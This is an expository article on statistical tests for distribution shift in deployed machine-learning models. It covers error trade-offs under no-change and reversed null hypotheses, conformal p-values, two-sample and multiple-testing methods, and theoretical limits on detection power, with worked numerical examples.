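# The null hypothesis in tests for distribution shift, and the balance between false alarms and missed shifts

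## What a shift test decides and which error it controls

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built and evaluated a machine-learning model (the reference data) and the data the model receives in use (the deployment data). Statisticians treat each dataset as draws from a probability distribution, P for the reference data and Q for the deployment data. The evaluation results should carry over to deployment if Q equals P, but they may not if Q differs from P, and the discrepancy can be large. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on another that showed the same kinds of scene in different regions. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98% to 84%.

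Not every shift harms performance. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, give the example of mildly corrupted images, which differ from the training images but do not necessarily make the classifier less accurate. A monitor can therefore look for a change in the data or for a drop in performance, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats these as separate stages with separate tests. Measuring performance requires the correct answers, or labels, for deployment cases. In medicine, these are often delayed, expensive or unavailable.

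A shift test is a rule that turns a sample from Q into a decision, usually whether to raise an alarm. We observe only samples from P and Q, and these vary by chance, so any such rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, reporting a shift when there is none, and sometimes miss a real shift. The test's designer can guarantee in advance a limit on the probability of one of these errors. The probability of the other then depends on the amount of data and the size of the shift.

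### One input, a batch or a stream

A test can judge as little as a single input, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Dadalto and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which a score measures how well the input suits the model and the detector rejects any input that scores below a threshold. An unusual input is weak evidence about Q as a whole, because P produces unusual inputs too. A detector set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs will reject about 500 of every 10,000 even when nothing has changed.

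A batch test compares a window of recent inputs with a window of reference data. Dadalto and colleagues compute a score for every input in both windows, then take the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). Testing a batch can detect differences too slight to notice in a single input. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that the share of shifted windows detected generally rose with window size, though the increase varied widely between methods. However, waiting for the window to fill delays detection.

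When data arrive in a stream, the monitor can decide again at every step. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the running risk, the model's performance loss tracked over time. Its null hypothesis is that this risk never exceeds its nominal level by more than a stated tolerance, and the method is designed to limit the probability of an alarm while that hypothesis holds. Repeated decisions add difficulties, but the two kinds of error are the same as for one batch.

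### Why the two hypotheses are not treated alike

The theory behind these rules goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about the distribution that the investigator keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The alternative hypothesis covers the other possibilities under consideration. Before seeing the data, the investigator chooses which outcomes will lead to rejecting the null. Rejecting a true null is an error of the first kind, and failing to reject a false one is an error of the second kind.

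Neyman and Pearson remarked that errors of the first kind are "very easy to control". The null hypothesis specifies the probability of every possible outcome, so the investigator adds up the probabilities of the outcomes in the rejection set and shrinks the set until the total is low enough. The upper limit chosen for this total is the level of the test, alpha, which is often 5% by convention. The calculation doesn't depend on the alternative or require much data.

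We cannot control errors of the second kind in the same way, because "there has been a shift" covers many distributions, some far from P and some very close to it. The probability of rejecting the null therefore has a definite value only for a particular alternative and sample size. That probability is the power of the test against that alternative, and the probability of a miss is one minus the power.

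Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, take as their null that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They show that power depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, roughly the work needed to reshape one into the other, multiplied by the square root of the number of test samples. Power approaches 1 as this product grows without limit, but it can be no higher than alpha as the product shrinks to zero, so the test then detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms.

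In monitoring, which error a test should guarantee to limit depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed shift, not on mathematics. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, so Neyman and Pearson left the balance to the investigator. In practice, the choice of null hypothesis often determines which error is limited before anyone has discussed the consequences.

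### One hundred cases under the no-change null

Suppose a classifier had a 10% error rate when its developers evaluated it, and its operators regard 15% as degraded. 100 labelled cases now arrive from deployment. We assume that the 10% is known exactly and that the cases are independent, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution.

The first assumption to check is that the observations are independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting a million data packets from a single simulation run as a million observations, because the run is one observation. A hundred scans from five patients would raise the same problem, and the figures below would be too optimistic.

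The usual null hypothesis, the no-change null, is that the error rate is still 10% or lower. Rejecting it means raising an alarm. At a level of 5%, the exact binomial test raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, which happens 4.0% of the time when the true rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 15 would raise the false alarm rate to 7.3%, so 16 is the lowest threshold the 5% level allows.

If the true error rate is 15%, the expected number of errors is 15, just short of the threshold, and the test misses the degradation 57% of the time. It misses 86% of the time if the true rate is 12%, and 13% of the time if the true rate is 20%. The miss rate is therefore a function of the model's true error rate, and the 5% level alone does not determine it.

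Suppose the count is 12. The test raises no alarm, but this does not show that the model is fine. The p-value, the probability of at least 12 errors if the rate is still 10%, is about 30%. As Krishnamachari puts it, a small p-value is evidence against the null, but a large one is only an absence of evidence against it. An exact 90% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 19%, so the data are consistent with both an unchanged model and a badly degraded one.

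Medical statisticians have warned against this misreading for decades. The standard reference is Altman and Bland's one-page note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). One of their cases is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, which enrolled 100 patients although the reported sample-size calculation had required 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference its investigators cared about was real. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were significant on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality.

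The same ambiguity remains with far more data when the differences of interest are small. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether compressing language models to run more cheaply reduces their accuracy. The null hypothesis is that accuracy stays the same. One compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 percentage points below the original on about 20,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.13 points. None of their three tests rejected the null at the 5% level, but the result is about as compatible with a loss of 0.4 points as with no loss. Kübler and colleagues caution that a version that barely passes may still be slightly worse.

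Treating the absence of an alarm as a pass also rewards collecting less data. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, examined a cancer biology project that had repeated 15 experiments originally reported as finding no effect. The project counted a replication as successful if neither the original nor the replication reached significance, and 11 of the 15 qualified. Pawel and colleagues point out that anyone can meet this criterion by making the replication small enough, and that it doesn't limit how often a real effect is wrongly declared absent. When they required positive evidence that each effect was small, by a generous standard, 4 of the 15 passed. Likewise, in the classifier example, with 20 labelled cases instead of 100, the no-change test alarms at 5 or more errors and misses a true 15% error rate 83% of the time.

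### The same cases under the reversed null

To get positive evidence that the model is acceptable, the operators have to make "unacceptable" the null hypothesis. In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2018) describe an equivalence test as one that reverses the usual question, by testing whether the data can rule out a difference as large as the margin, which is the smallest difference that matters. The one-sided form, which rules out only a difference for the worse, is a non-inferiority test. The reversal also works for whole distributions, with a margin on the distance between P and Q, but it is easier to follow with an error rate.

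In the example, the margin is five percentage points, and the reversed null is that the error rate is 15% or more. Rejecting this null means certifying the model as acceptable, so the level now caps the probability of a false certificate. At a level of 5%, the exact test certifies the model if it makes 8 errors or fewer. A model with a true error rate of 15% makes that few errors 2.7% of the time. A limit of 9 errors would raise this probability to 5.5%, which exceeds the level.

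The test often fails to certify healthy models. A model that still has its original 10% error rate makes 8 errors or fewer only 32% of the time, so the test fails to certify it 68% of the time. With 20 cases, the test would certify only a model that made no errors, which a healthy model achieves 12% of the time. With 18 or fewer, it could not certify any model. A shortage of data therefore counts against the model under the reversed null but in its favour under the no-change null.

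The guarantee holds only if the operators fix the margin before they see the results. If a model makes 12 errors in 100, the test does not certify it against a margin of 15%. An operator who then raised the margin to 20% could issue the certificate, because a model with a true error rate of 20% makes 12 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. Campbell and Gustafson show that if the analyst always picks the narrowest margin that works, the procedure declares equivalence every time.

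Reversing the null hypothesis changes what counts as a false positive (type I error). Depending on the null, a 5% limit on false positives applies either to needless alarms or to bad models that pass the test.

| | No-change null: error rate is 10% or less | Reversed null: error rate is 15% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the null means | Alarm | Certificate |
| Null rejected at | 16 errors or more | 8 errors or fewer |
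| False positive (capped by the level) | False alarm: 4.0% at a true rate of 10% | False certificate: 2.7% at a true rate of 15% |
| False negative (not capped) | Missed degradation: 57% at a true rate of 15% | Healthy model not certified: 68% at a true rate of 10% |

### When the direction matters

Neither test rejects its null when the model makes between 9 and 15 errors on 100 cases. This happens 64% of the time for a healthy model and 54% of the time for a model with a 15% error rate. If operators keep the model running by default and withdraw it only after an alarm, a degraded model stays in service 57% of the time. If they keep it running only with a certificate, that figure falls to 2.7%, but they also withdraw most healthy models.

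Moving the threshold does not make up for having too little data. A single cut-off, with an alarm at 13 or more errors and a pass below that, gives about 20% false alarms and 25% misses. These rates are more balanced, but few people would accept either.

More cases do help. In the normal approximation to the binomial, the sample size that holds both errors to 5% is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05)² ≈ 467,

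where 1.645 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. With 470 cases the no-change test alarms above 57.7 errors and the reversed test certifies below 57.8, so the two have become almost the same rule. Exact binomial tests at that size alarm at 59 or more and certify at 57 or fewer, which leaves a single count, 58, undecided. The direction of the null hypothesis now hardly matters.

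The figure of 470 applies only to this margin, however, because the required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Operators who cared about a rise from 10% to 12.5% would need about 1,700 labelled cases. Where labels are scarce or the tolerable loss is small, a monitor may operate mostly at sample sizes where the choice of null decides the outcome.

With much more data than the margin requires, the same error count can both raise an alarm in the no-change test and certify the model in the reversed test. Given 2,000 cases, the no-change test raises an alarm at 223 or more errors, and the reversed test certifies the model at 273 or fewer, again by the normal approximation. A count of 240, an error rate of 12%, does both. These results are consistent because the model's underlying error rate has almost certainly risen above 10% but remained below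 15%.

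## Tests that assume nothing has changed

Most shift detectors lack the labelled cases and known error rate that the tests in the classifier example relied on. Instead, they score how unusual each input is and use reference data to establish which scores are ordinary. Their null hypothesis of no change is that the new data come from P.

### Scoring one input

Many scores start from a classifier's softmax output, the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. If even the highest probability is low, the input may be unusual. Other scores measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from the average features of each class. A raw score of 7.3 means nothing on its own, so the detector's designers set aside n reference inputs that played no part in training and score those too. Comparing a new input with them gives its conformal p-value:

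p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 20 of 999 reference scores are at least as extreme as the new one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 2.1%, and a test at the 5% level flags the input.

The p-value is valid if, for every alpha, the probability that an input from P receives a p-value of alpha or less is at most alpha. The proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from P are exchangeable, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also gives examples of exchangeable data that are not independent.

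Under the null hypothesis, the new score and the n reference scores are n + 1 exchangeable values. Multiplying the p-value by n + 1 gives the number of these values, including the new score, that are at least as extreme as the new score. If there are no ties, this number is the new score's rank, counting from the most extreme, and exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely. If k is alpha × (n + 1), rounded down, then the p-value is at most alpha exactly when the rank is at most k. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most alpha. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they can only make false alarms rarer.

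This argument holds however poor the score is. Even random scores would give valid p-values, although a detector using them would flag shifted inputs no more often than ordinary ones.

With n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input gets when its score is more extreme than all of them. This is 0.1% with 999 reference scores and 1% with 99. With 18 it is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a test at the 5% level could not flag any input.

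The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the designers might have drawn, but they have only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that for a continuous score, the false alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 100 reference scores and a level of 10%, the average rate is 9.9%, but the designers have a 5.5% chance of drawing a set whose rate exceeds 15%.

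Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. The stronger guarantee reduces the test's power. With 1,000 reference scores, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

### Comparing a batch

Statisticians call a test that compares two windows of data a two-sample test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many such tests on images in *Failing Loudly*. In one, they passed both sets of images through a ten-class classifier, which reduced each image to ten probabilities, and then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's probabilities.

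Each of the ten tests can raise a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The batch counts as shifted only if at least one p-value is below 0.5%. The total false alarm rate is then at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, regardless of how the ten probabilities depend on each other.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic works best when a large share of the inputs changes. If 2% of deployment inputs become highly abnormal and the rest stay as they were, the two true cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.02 at any point. With 1,000 inputs in each window, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the largest observed gap is about 0.06 or more. The Anderson-Darling test, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* also lists as an option, gives more weight to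 the tails. Both tests examine one variable at a time, so running them on each output separately cannot reveal a change only in the correlation between outputs.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, express the squared discrepancy as

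MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference data, plus the average similarity within the deployment data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal too, and the result is zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition: MMD is the largest difference between the mean of a function under P and its mean under Q, over a class of smooth functions that the kernel determines.

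The kernel therefore determines which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that with a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is zero for any two distributions that share a mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. They illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, both with mean zero and variance one. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

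An MMD estimated from samples is rarely exactly zero, so the test needs to know how large it gets by chance. A permutation test finds out by pooling the two windows, shuffling which inputs count as reference and which as deployment, and recomputing the statistic. After M shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original) / (M + 1).

This resembles the conformal p-value because the logic is the same. If P equals Q, the original labelling is one more shuffle, and its statistic is no more likely than the others to be among the largest. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the p-value for a single outlier as a special case of a permutation test. They add that the 1 in the numerator and denominator is essential, since without it the p-value could be zero even when the null is true.

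Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two windows apart. Rabanser and colleagues trained one on half of the data and tested it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time, and a binomial test shows whether it did significantly better. The method performed badly with 100 deployment images or fewer, but improved with more.

The choice of representation matters as much as the choice of test. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results on different representations of the same data. Reducing an image to ten probabilities discards most of its content. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a shift that leaves these probabilities unchanged is easy to construct, though they expected such shifts to be rare unless someone creates them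 deliberately. In their experiments, running a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten probabilities worked best overall. They were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

### Testing many inputs at once

A detector that tests every input separately can produce mostly false alarms even if each test is valid. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and a test at the 5% level catches them all. It also flags about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so 83% of its alarms are false.

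The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of ordinary inputs among those that the detector flags. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest j for which the jth p-value is at most alpha × j/m.
3. Flag the j inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such j.

The threshold becomes more lenient as more inputs stand out. If a batch has no outliers, every flag is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means flagging anything in at most 5% of such batches.

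The procedure works if the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are not, because they share a reference set. If that set happens to contain few extreme scores, every new input tends to receive a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence satisfies a condition called positive regression dependence, under which the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below alpha.

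The same dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a common way to test whether a batch contains any outliers. It sums −2 log p over the inputs and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution, a comparison that requires independent p-values. Bates and colleagues showed that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as reference inputs, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate is at least 72%. They also derived a corrected test.

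*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery rate is an average over datasets. Even when a test controls that rate, the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be higher.

The floor on conformal p-values is a bigger problem with many inputs. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that, with n reference scores and m new inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags either no inputs or at least m/((n + 1) × alpha). With 999 reference scores, 10,000 new inputs and a level of 5%, the minimum is 200. If the batch contained 50 obvious outliers and no other input stood out, the procedure would flag nothing. With 1,000 new inputs the minimum falls to 20, so the procedure could flag the 2% of extremely abnormal inputs that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was likely to miss.

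One remedy is to replace each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. Deng and Fu prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate if every input gets its own independent random draw. They also show that giving the lowest draws to the most extreme inputs can push the rate above alpha. Randomising lets the procedure flag inputs that the floor would have excluded, but Deng and Fu conclude that it is generally no substitute for a larger reference set.

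### Combining several scores for one input

A neural network can produce many scores for the same input, such as one from each layer, and adding them up can hide a shift. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution for ordinary inputs. If a shift raises the mean of one score by 1 and lowers the mean of the other by 1, the distribution of their sum does not change, so a test on the sum cannot detect the shift. Testing the scores separately has some power to detect it, although a test on the sum would be better if both means rose by 1.

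Magesh and colleagues therefore calculate a conformal p-value for each of K scores and apply a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, flagging the input if any p-value is at or below its threshold. They divide the usual thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K to allow for any dependence between an input's scores. They divide again by 1 + ε so that, with high probability, the false alarm limit holds for the particular reference set in use. With 11 scores, a level of 10% and ε = 1, a single score can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is about 0.15% or lower. A p-value that low requires at least 664 reference inputs, and Magesh and colleagues used 5,000.

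The method was tested on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At a false alarm rate of 10%, combining 11 scores detected 97% to 98% of images from each of four other datasets. The energy score alone, a popular summary of the classifier's outputs, detected 73% to 81%.

In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) combine evidence from the whole network. They calculate a p-value for each channel, which is one of the feature maps in a layer. They combine the p-values within each layer using Simes's method, which responds to a few very small p-values, and then combine the layers using Fisher's method, which accumulates moderate evidence. The p-values from different layers are not independent, but this doesn't invalidate the test. Haroush and colleagues rank Fisher's total against the totals for held-out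 images, which have the same dependence between layers, instead of comparing it with the chi-squared distribution.

In Haroush and colleagues' benchmark, this detector caught an average of 96.4% of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 64.7% for the best single-layer version. But to match earlier work, they estimated the null distributions for these runs from the training images. The network has already adapted to those images, which breaks exchangeability, so the validity proof no longer applies. They report that detection was much the same when they repeated the procedure with held-out images.

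### What counts as in-distribution

Even a valid p-value means little if its null hypothesis is unclear, and "the input comes from P" can be ambiguous. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies systems that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Its null hypothesis is that the box covers an object from one of the classes the system has learned. A car that is far away or cut off by the edge of the image still satisfies this null hypothesis, but its score may be very different.

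The first test ranked all boxes against a single reference set at the 5% level. Across groups of boxes divided by size and by contact with the image border, its false alarm rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes.

They then adjusted for the remaining differences in size and ranked each box only against reference boxes from its own group. The ranges narrowed to 0.8–7.5% on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6–5.8% on BDD100K. Both aspects of the grouping mattered. When they grouped by size alone, one group in BDD100K still had a false alarm rate of 36.2%.

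Grouping also helped find unknown objects. Lee and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which ordinary small boxes have much higher scores than ordinary large boxes. A single threshold for all boxes then has to be high enough for the small ones, and an unknown object in a large box never reaches it. On PASCAL-VOC, grouping and the size adjustment together raised the detection rate from about 20% to 63% at a nominal 5% level.

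Some groups still exceeded 5%. The reference boxes came from images on which the system had trained, and boxes in the same image are not independent, so exchangeability is doubtful. Grouping also requires enough reference boxes in each group for the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), to be low enough to raise an alarm. And the test can no longer detect a change in the mix of box sizes, because it compares each box only with boxes of similar size. Whether such a change should count as a shift depends on what the operators want to know.

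For an image classifier, the null hypothesis might be that the image belongs to any of the known classes or that it belongs to the class the model predicted. Haroush and colleagues test the first hypothesis by calculating a p-value for every class and rejecting only if the largest is at most alpha. Rejecting the second hypothesis could mean that the image is an outlier or that the model has misclassified an ordinary image. Because the data determine which class this second test examines, a nominal level of 5% no longer limits the error rate to 5%. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, Haroush and colleagues derive a bound of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 9.75%.

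Batch tests can also reject the null hypothesis because of a real but unimportant difference. Rabanser and colleagues tested the official split of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. Their tests detected a shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, and a direct comparison of the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The alarm was correct because the distributions do differ, but their check for harmful shifts found no threat to the classifier's accuracy.

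### Why this null is the default

Developers can calculate a false alarm rate from the reference data they already have, but they rarely have data from the shift they will encounter. Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on detection is possible without prior information about the distributions that might replace P. Haroush and colleagues add that no single test can be the most powerful against all of them. If developers have examples of bad inputs, they can calibrate conformal p-values on those examples and reverse the null, but the guarantee then covers only similar inputs.

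In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) tried to make rejection the default without such examples. Their system refuses to classify an input unless statistical tests show that the network's internal features for that input are significantly closer to one class than to the others. A type I error therefore means accepting an input that the system should have refused. A stringent version rejected about 10% of ordinary MNIST images, although the classifier's accuracy on such images was around 99%. Dziedzic and colleagues considered this rejection rate too high for some applications and loosened the tests.

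An input can be far from every class and still be clearly closer to one than to the others, so having a clear nearest class does not prove that an input comes from P. Dziedzic and colleagues added a limit on the distance from the predicted class to catch these cases. With settings that accepted 95.6% of ordinary MNIST digits, the system still accepted 18% of images from notMNIST, a dataset of letters.

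## Why a test can pass shifted data

A detector can stay within its false alarm limit and still be useless. For example, a detector that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a valid 5% level. Like a conformal test with random scores, it flags shifted inputs no more often than ordinary ones, so it would miss about 9,500 of 10,000 shifted inputs. Measuring its false alarm rate on reference data would not distinguish it from a good detector with the same level, because the two differ only in how often they flag data from Q.

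### The acceptance region

Most detectors flag an input if it falls in a rejection region. All other inputs make up the acceptance region. At level alpha, the acceptance region has probability at least 1 − alpha under P, whatever Q is. The detection rate is the probability of the rejection region under Q, which is zero if Q lies entirely inside the acceptance region.

Such a Q can be very different from P. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a camera freezes on one ordinary frame and sends it to a classifier repeatedly. If P is continuous, it gives that exact frame probability 0, while Q gives it probability 1, so the distance is 1. A detector that judges one input at a time still accepts the frame every time. The detection rate cannot exceed the false alarm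 rate plus the total variation distance, but the distance sets no useful lower limit on the detection rate.

Deciding partly at random helps only a little. Let r(x) be the probability that a detector flags input x. If the detector's level is alpha, r(x) averages at most alpha over P, so r(x) is at most alpha for some input. If Q consists of that input repeated, the detection rate is also at most alpha. So no detector with a 5% level can guarantee a detection rate above 5% against every Q. The random alarm guarantees 5%, so its worst-case detection rate is the best possible at that level.

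El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006), in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, treat detection as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows P exactly and tries to minimise misses within a fixed false alarm limit, alpha, while the adversary chooses Q to maximise misses. They found that "soft" strategies, which need not give a definite yes or no for each input, can do significantly better than "hard" ones. But the learner can guarantee a detection rate above alpha only if the adversary's choice of Q is restricted.

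### Shifts that leave the statistic unchanged

A batch test would detect the frozen camera immediately. But batch tests reduce the data to a statistic, so they similarly cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of that statistic unchanged.

Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and a t-test checks whether the batch mean differs from 0. If the standard deviation rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the t statistic keeps the same distribution, because it divides the batch mean by a standard error estimated from the same batch. The test therefore raises an alarm 5% of the time, whether the batch has 20 inputs or 20 million. A test of the variance would detect the change almost every time with 20 inputs.

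*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that scores for single inputs have the same problem, even when P is known exactly. The proof assumes that different inputs can share the same score, and constructs Q by moving probability between inputs with equal scores. Q differs from P, but the scores have the same distribution under both. The detection rate therefore equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing.

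Zhang and colleagues' first example has two independent standard normal coordinates and uses the log density under P as the score, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. To construct Q, they draw a point from P and flip the sign of its second coordinate if the two signs differ. All the points now lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have not changed, so a test on the score cannot detect the shift. Testing each coordinate separately would also fail, but a test of the correlation between them, which has risen from 0 to 0.64, would usually detect the shift with about 20 points. The second example moves every point onto a diagonal line while preserving its distance from the origin. P gives that line probability 0, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1, but the distribution of the score is still the same.

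The theorem shows that for each score there is some shift the score cannot detect, but the undetectable shift may differ from one score to another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after someone has specified which shifts matter.

### Dividing power among many kinds of shift

Some batch tests can detect any difference between P and Q, given enough data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can do this for a single variable, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel can do it for many variables together. With a limited sample, however, these tests may have little power against most differences.

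In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) puts a limit on this power for independent observations of one variable whose distribution under the null is known. He describes each departure from P by a direction and a size. The direction is the shape of the change. One direction might move probability from low values to high ones, another might move it from the middle to both ends, and others might add finer and finer ripples to the density. Size is measured in units proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so for the best test designed for its direction, a departure of a given size is equally hard to detect at any n.

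For any collection of directions that are uncorrelated under P, the limit is

g₁² + g₂² + … ≤ alpha × (1 − alpha) × (exp(K²) − 1),

where gᵢ is the largest difference between the test's power and alpha in the ith direction, for departures of size up to K. The right-hand side does not depend on the test or on the sample size. It works like a budget, in which more power in one direction leaves less for the others.

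With alpha at 5% and K at 2, the budget is about 2.55. The best one-sided test for a single direction has 64% power against a departure of size 2. A test with equal power in each of 100 directions has power of at most 5% + √(2.55/100), or 21%, in each one. With 1,000 directions, the maximum is 10%, twice the false alarm rate.

Collecting more data makes any fixed shift larger in Janssen's units, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will eventually detect it, but the same limit on power then applies to smaller shifts. Janssen reports that this test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median, and he advises statisticians to find out which departures their software's tests favour. Adaptive tests, which use the data to choose the directions they favour, do not remove the problem. Janssen (2003) points out in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* that no adaptive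 test is superior overall.

A single test can offer a guarantee against many shifts if they are visible at a coarse enough resolution. Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, divides the possible observations into cells and considers only shifts that change the cell probabilities by at least a fixed total amount. If the effective number of cells is of the same order as the sample size, some tests have probabilities of false alarms and missed shifts that both fall exponentially as data accumulate, uniformly over all these shifts. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells with three features and a million with six. The guarantee also doesn't cover shifts that only rearrange probability within cells.

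### Learning a detector from reference data

These limits apply even when P is known, and developers usually have only a sample from it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether an algorithm can learn to detect shifts from n labelled examples from P and none from Q. They call detection learnable if, as n grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector in a chosen class could achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair of P and Q under consideration. This standard does not penalise the algorithm for shifts that no detector in the class could catch.

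If P and Q can be any pair, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice of what to reject, because P and Q may overlap. Suppose 10% of P lies in a region B, and half of the deployment inputs come from Q. If Q lies entirely in B, the best detector rejects B and makes errors on 5% of all inputs; accepting B would raise that to 50%. If Q lies somewhere that P never reaches, the best detector accepts B and makes no errors; rejecting B would raise that to 5%. The reference data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the algorithm choose between accepting and rejecting B.

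Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable when the class of detectors meets three conditions. The class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how intricately its detectors can divide up the inputs. For every input, it contains a detector that rejects that input. And there is no limit on how many distinct inputs a detector can accept. In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to make a class learnable. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for algorithms that only rank inputs from most to least ordinary, so a badly chosen threshold does not fully explain the failure.

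They also identify cases in which detection is learnable. With fully connected neural networks and no overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result offers little reassurance because the number of possible 32 × 32 colour images has 7,399 digits.

Another condition places upper and lower limits on the density of an equal mixture of P and Q throughout a bounded region. The upper limit prevents Q from concentrating on a single frame. The lower limit means that every part of the region belongs to P or Q, so the absence of reference data in a part is evidence that it belongs to Q. Detection is learnable under this condition if the class of detectors also has limited capacity and contains an error-free detector for each pair of P and Q. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work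 everywhere.

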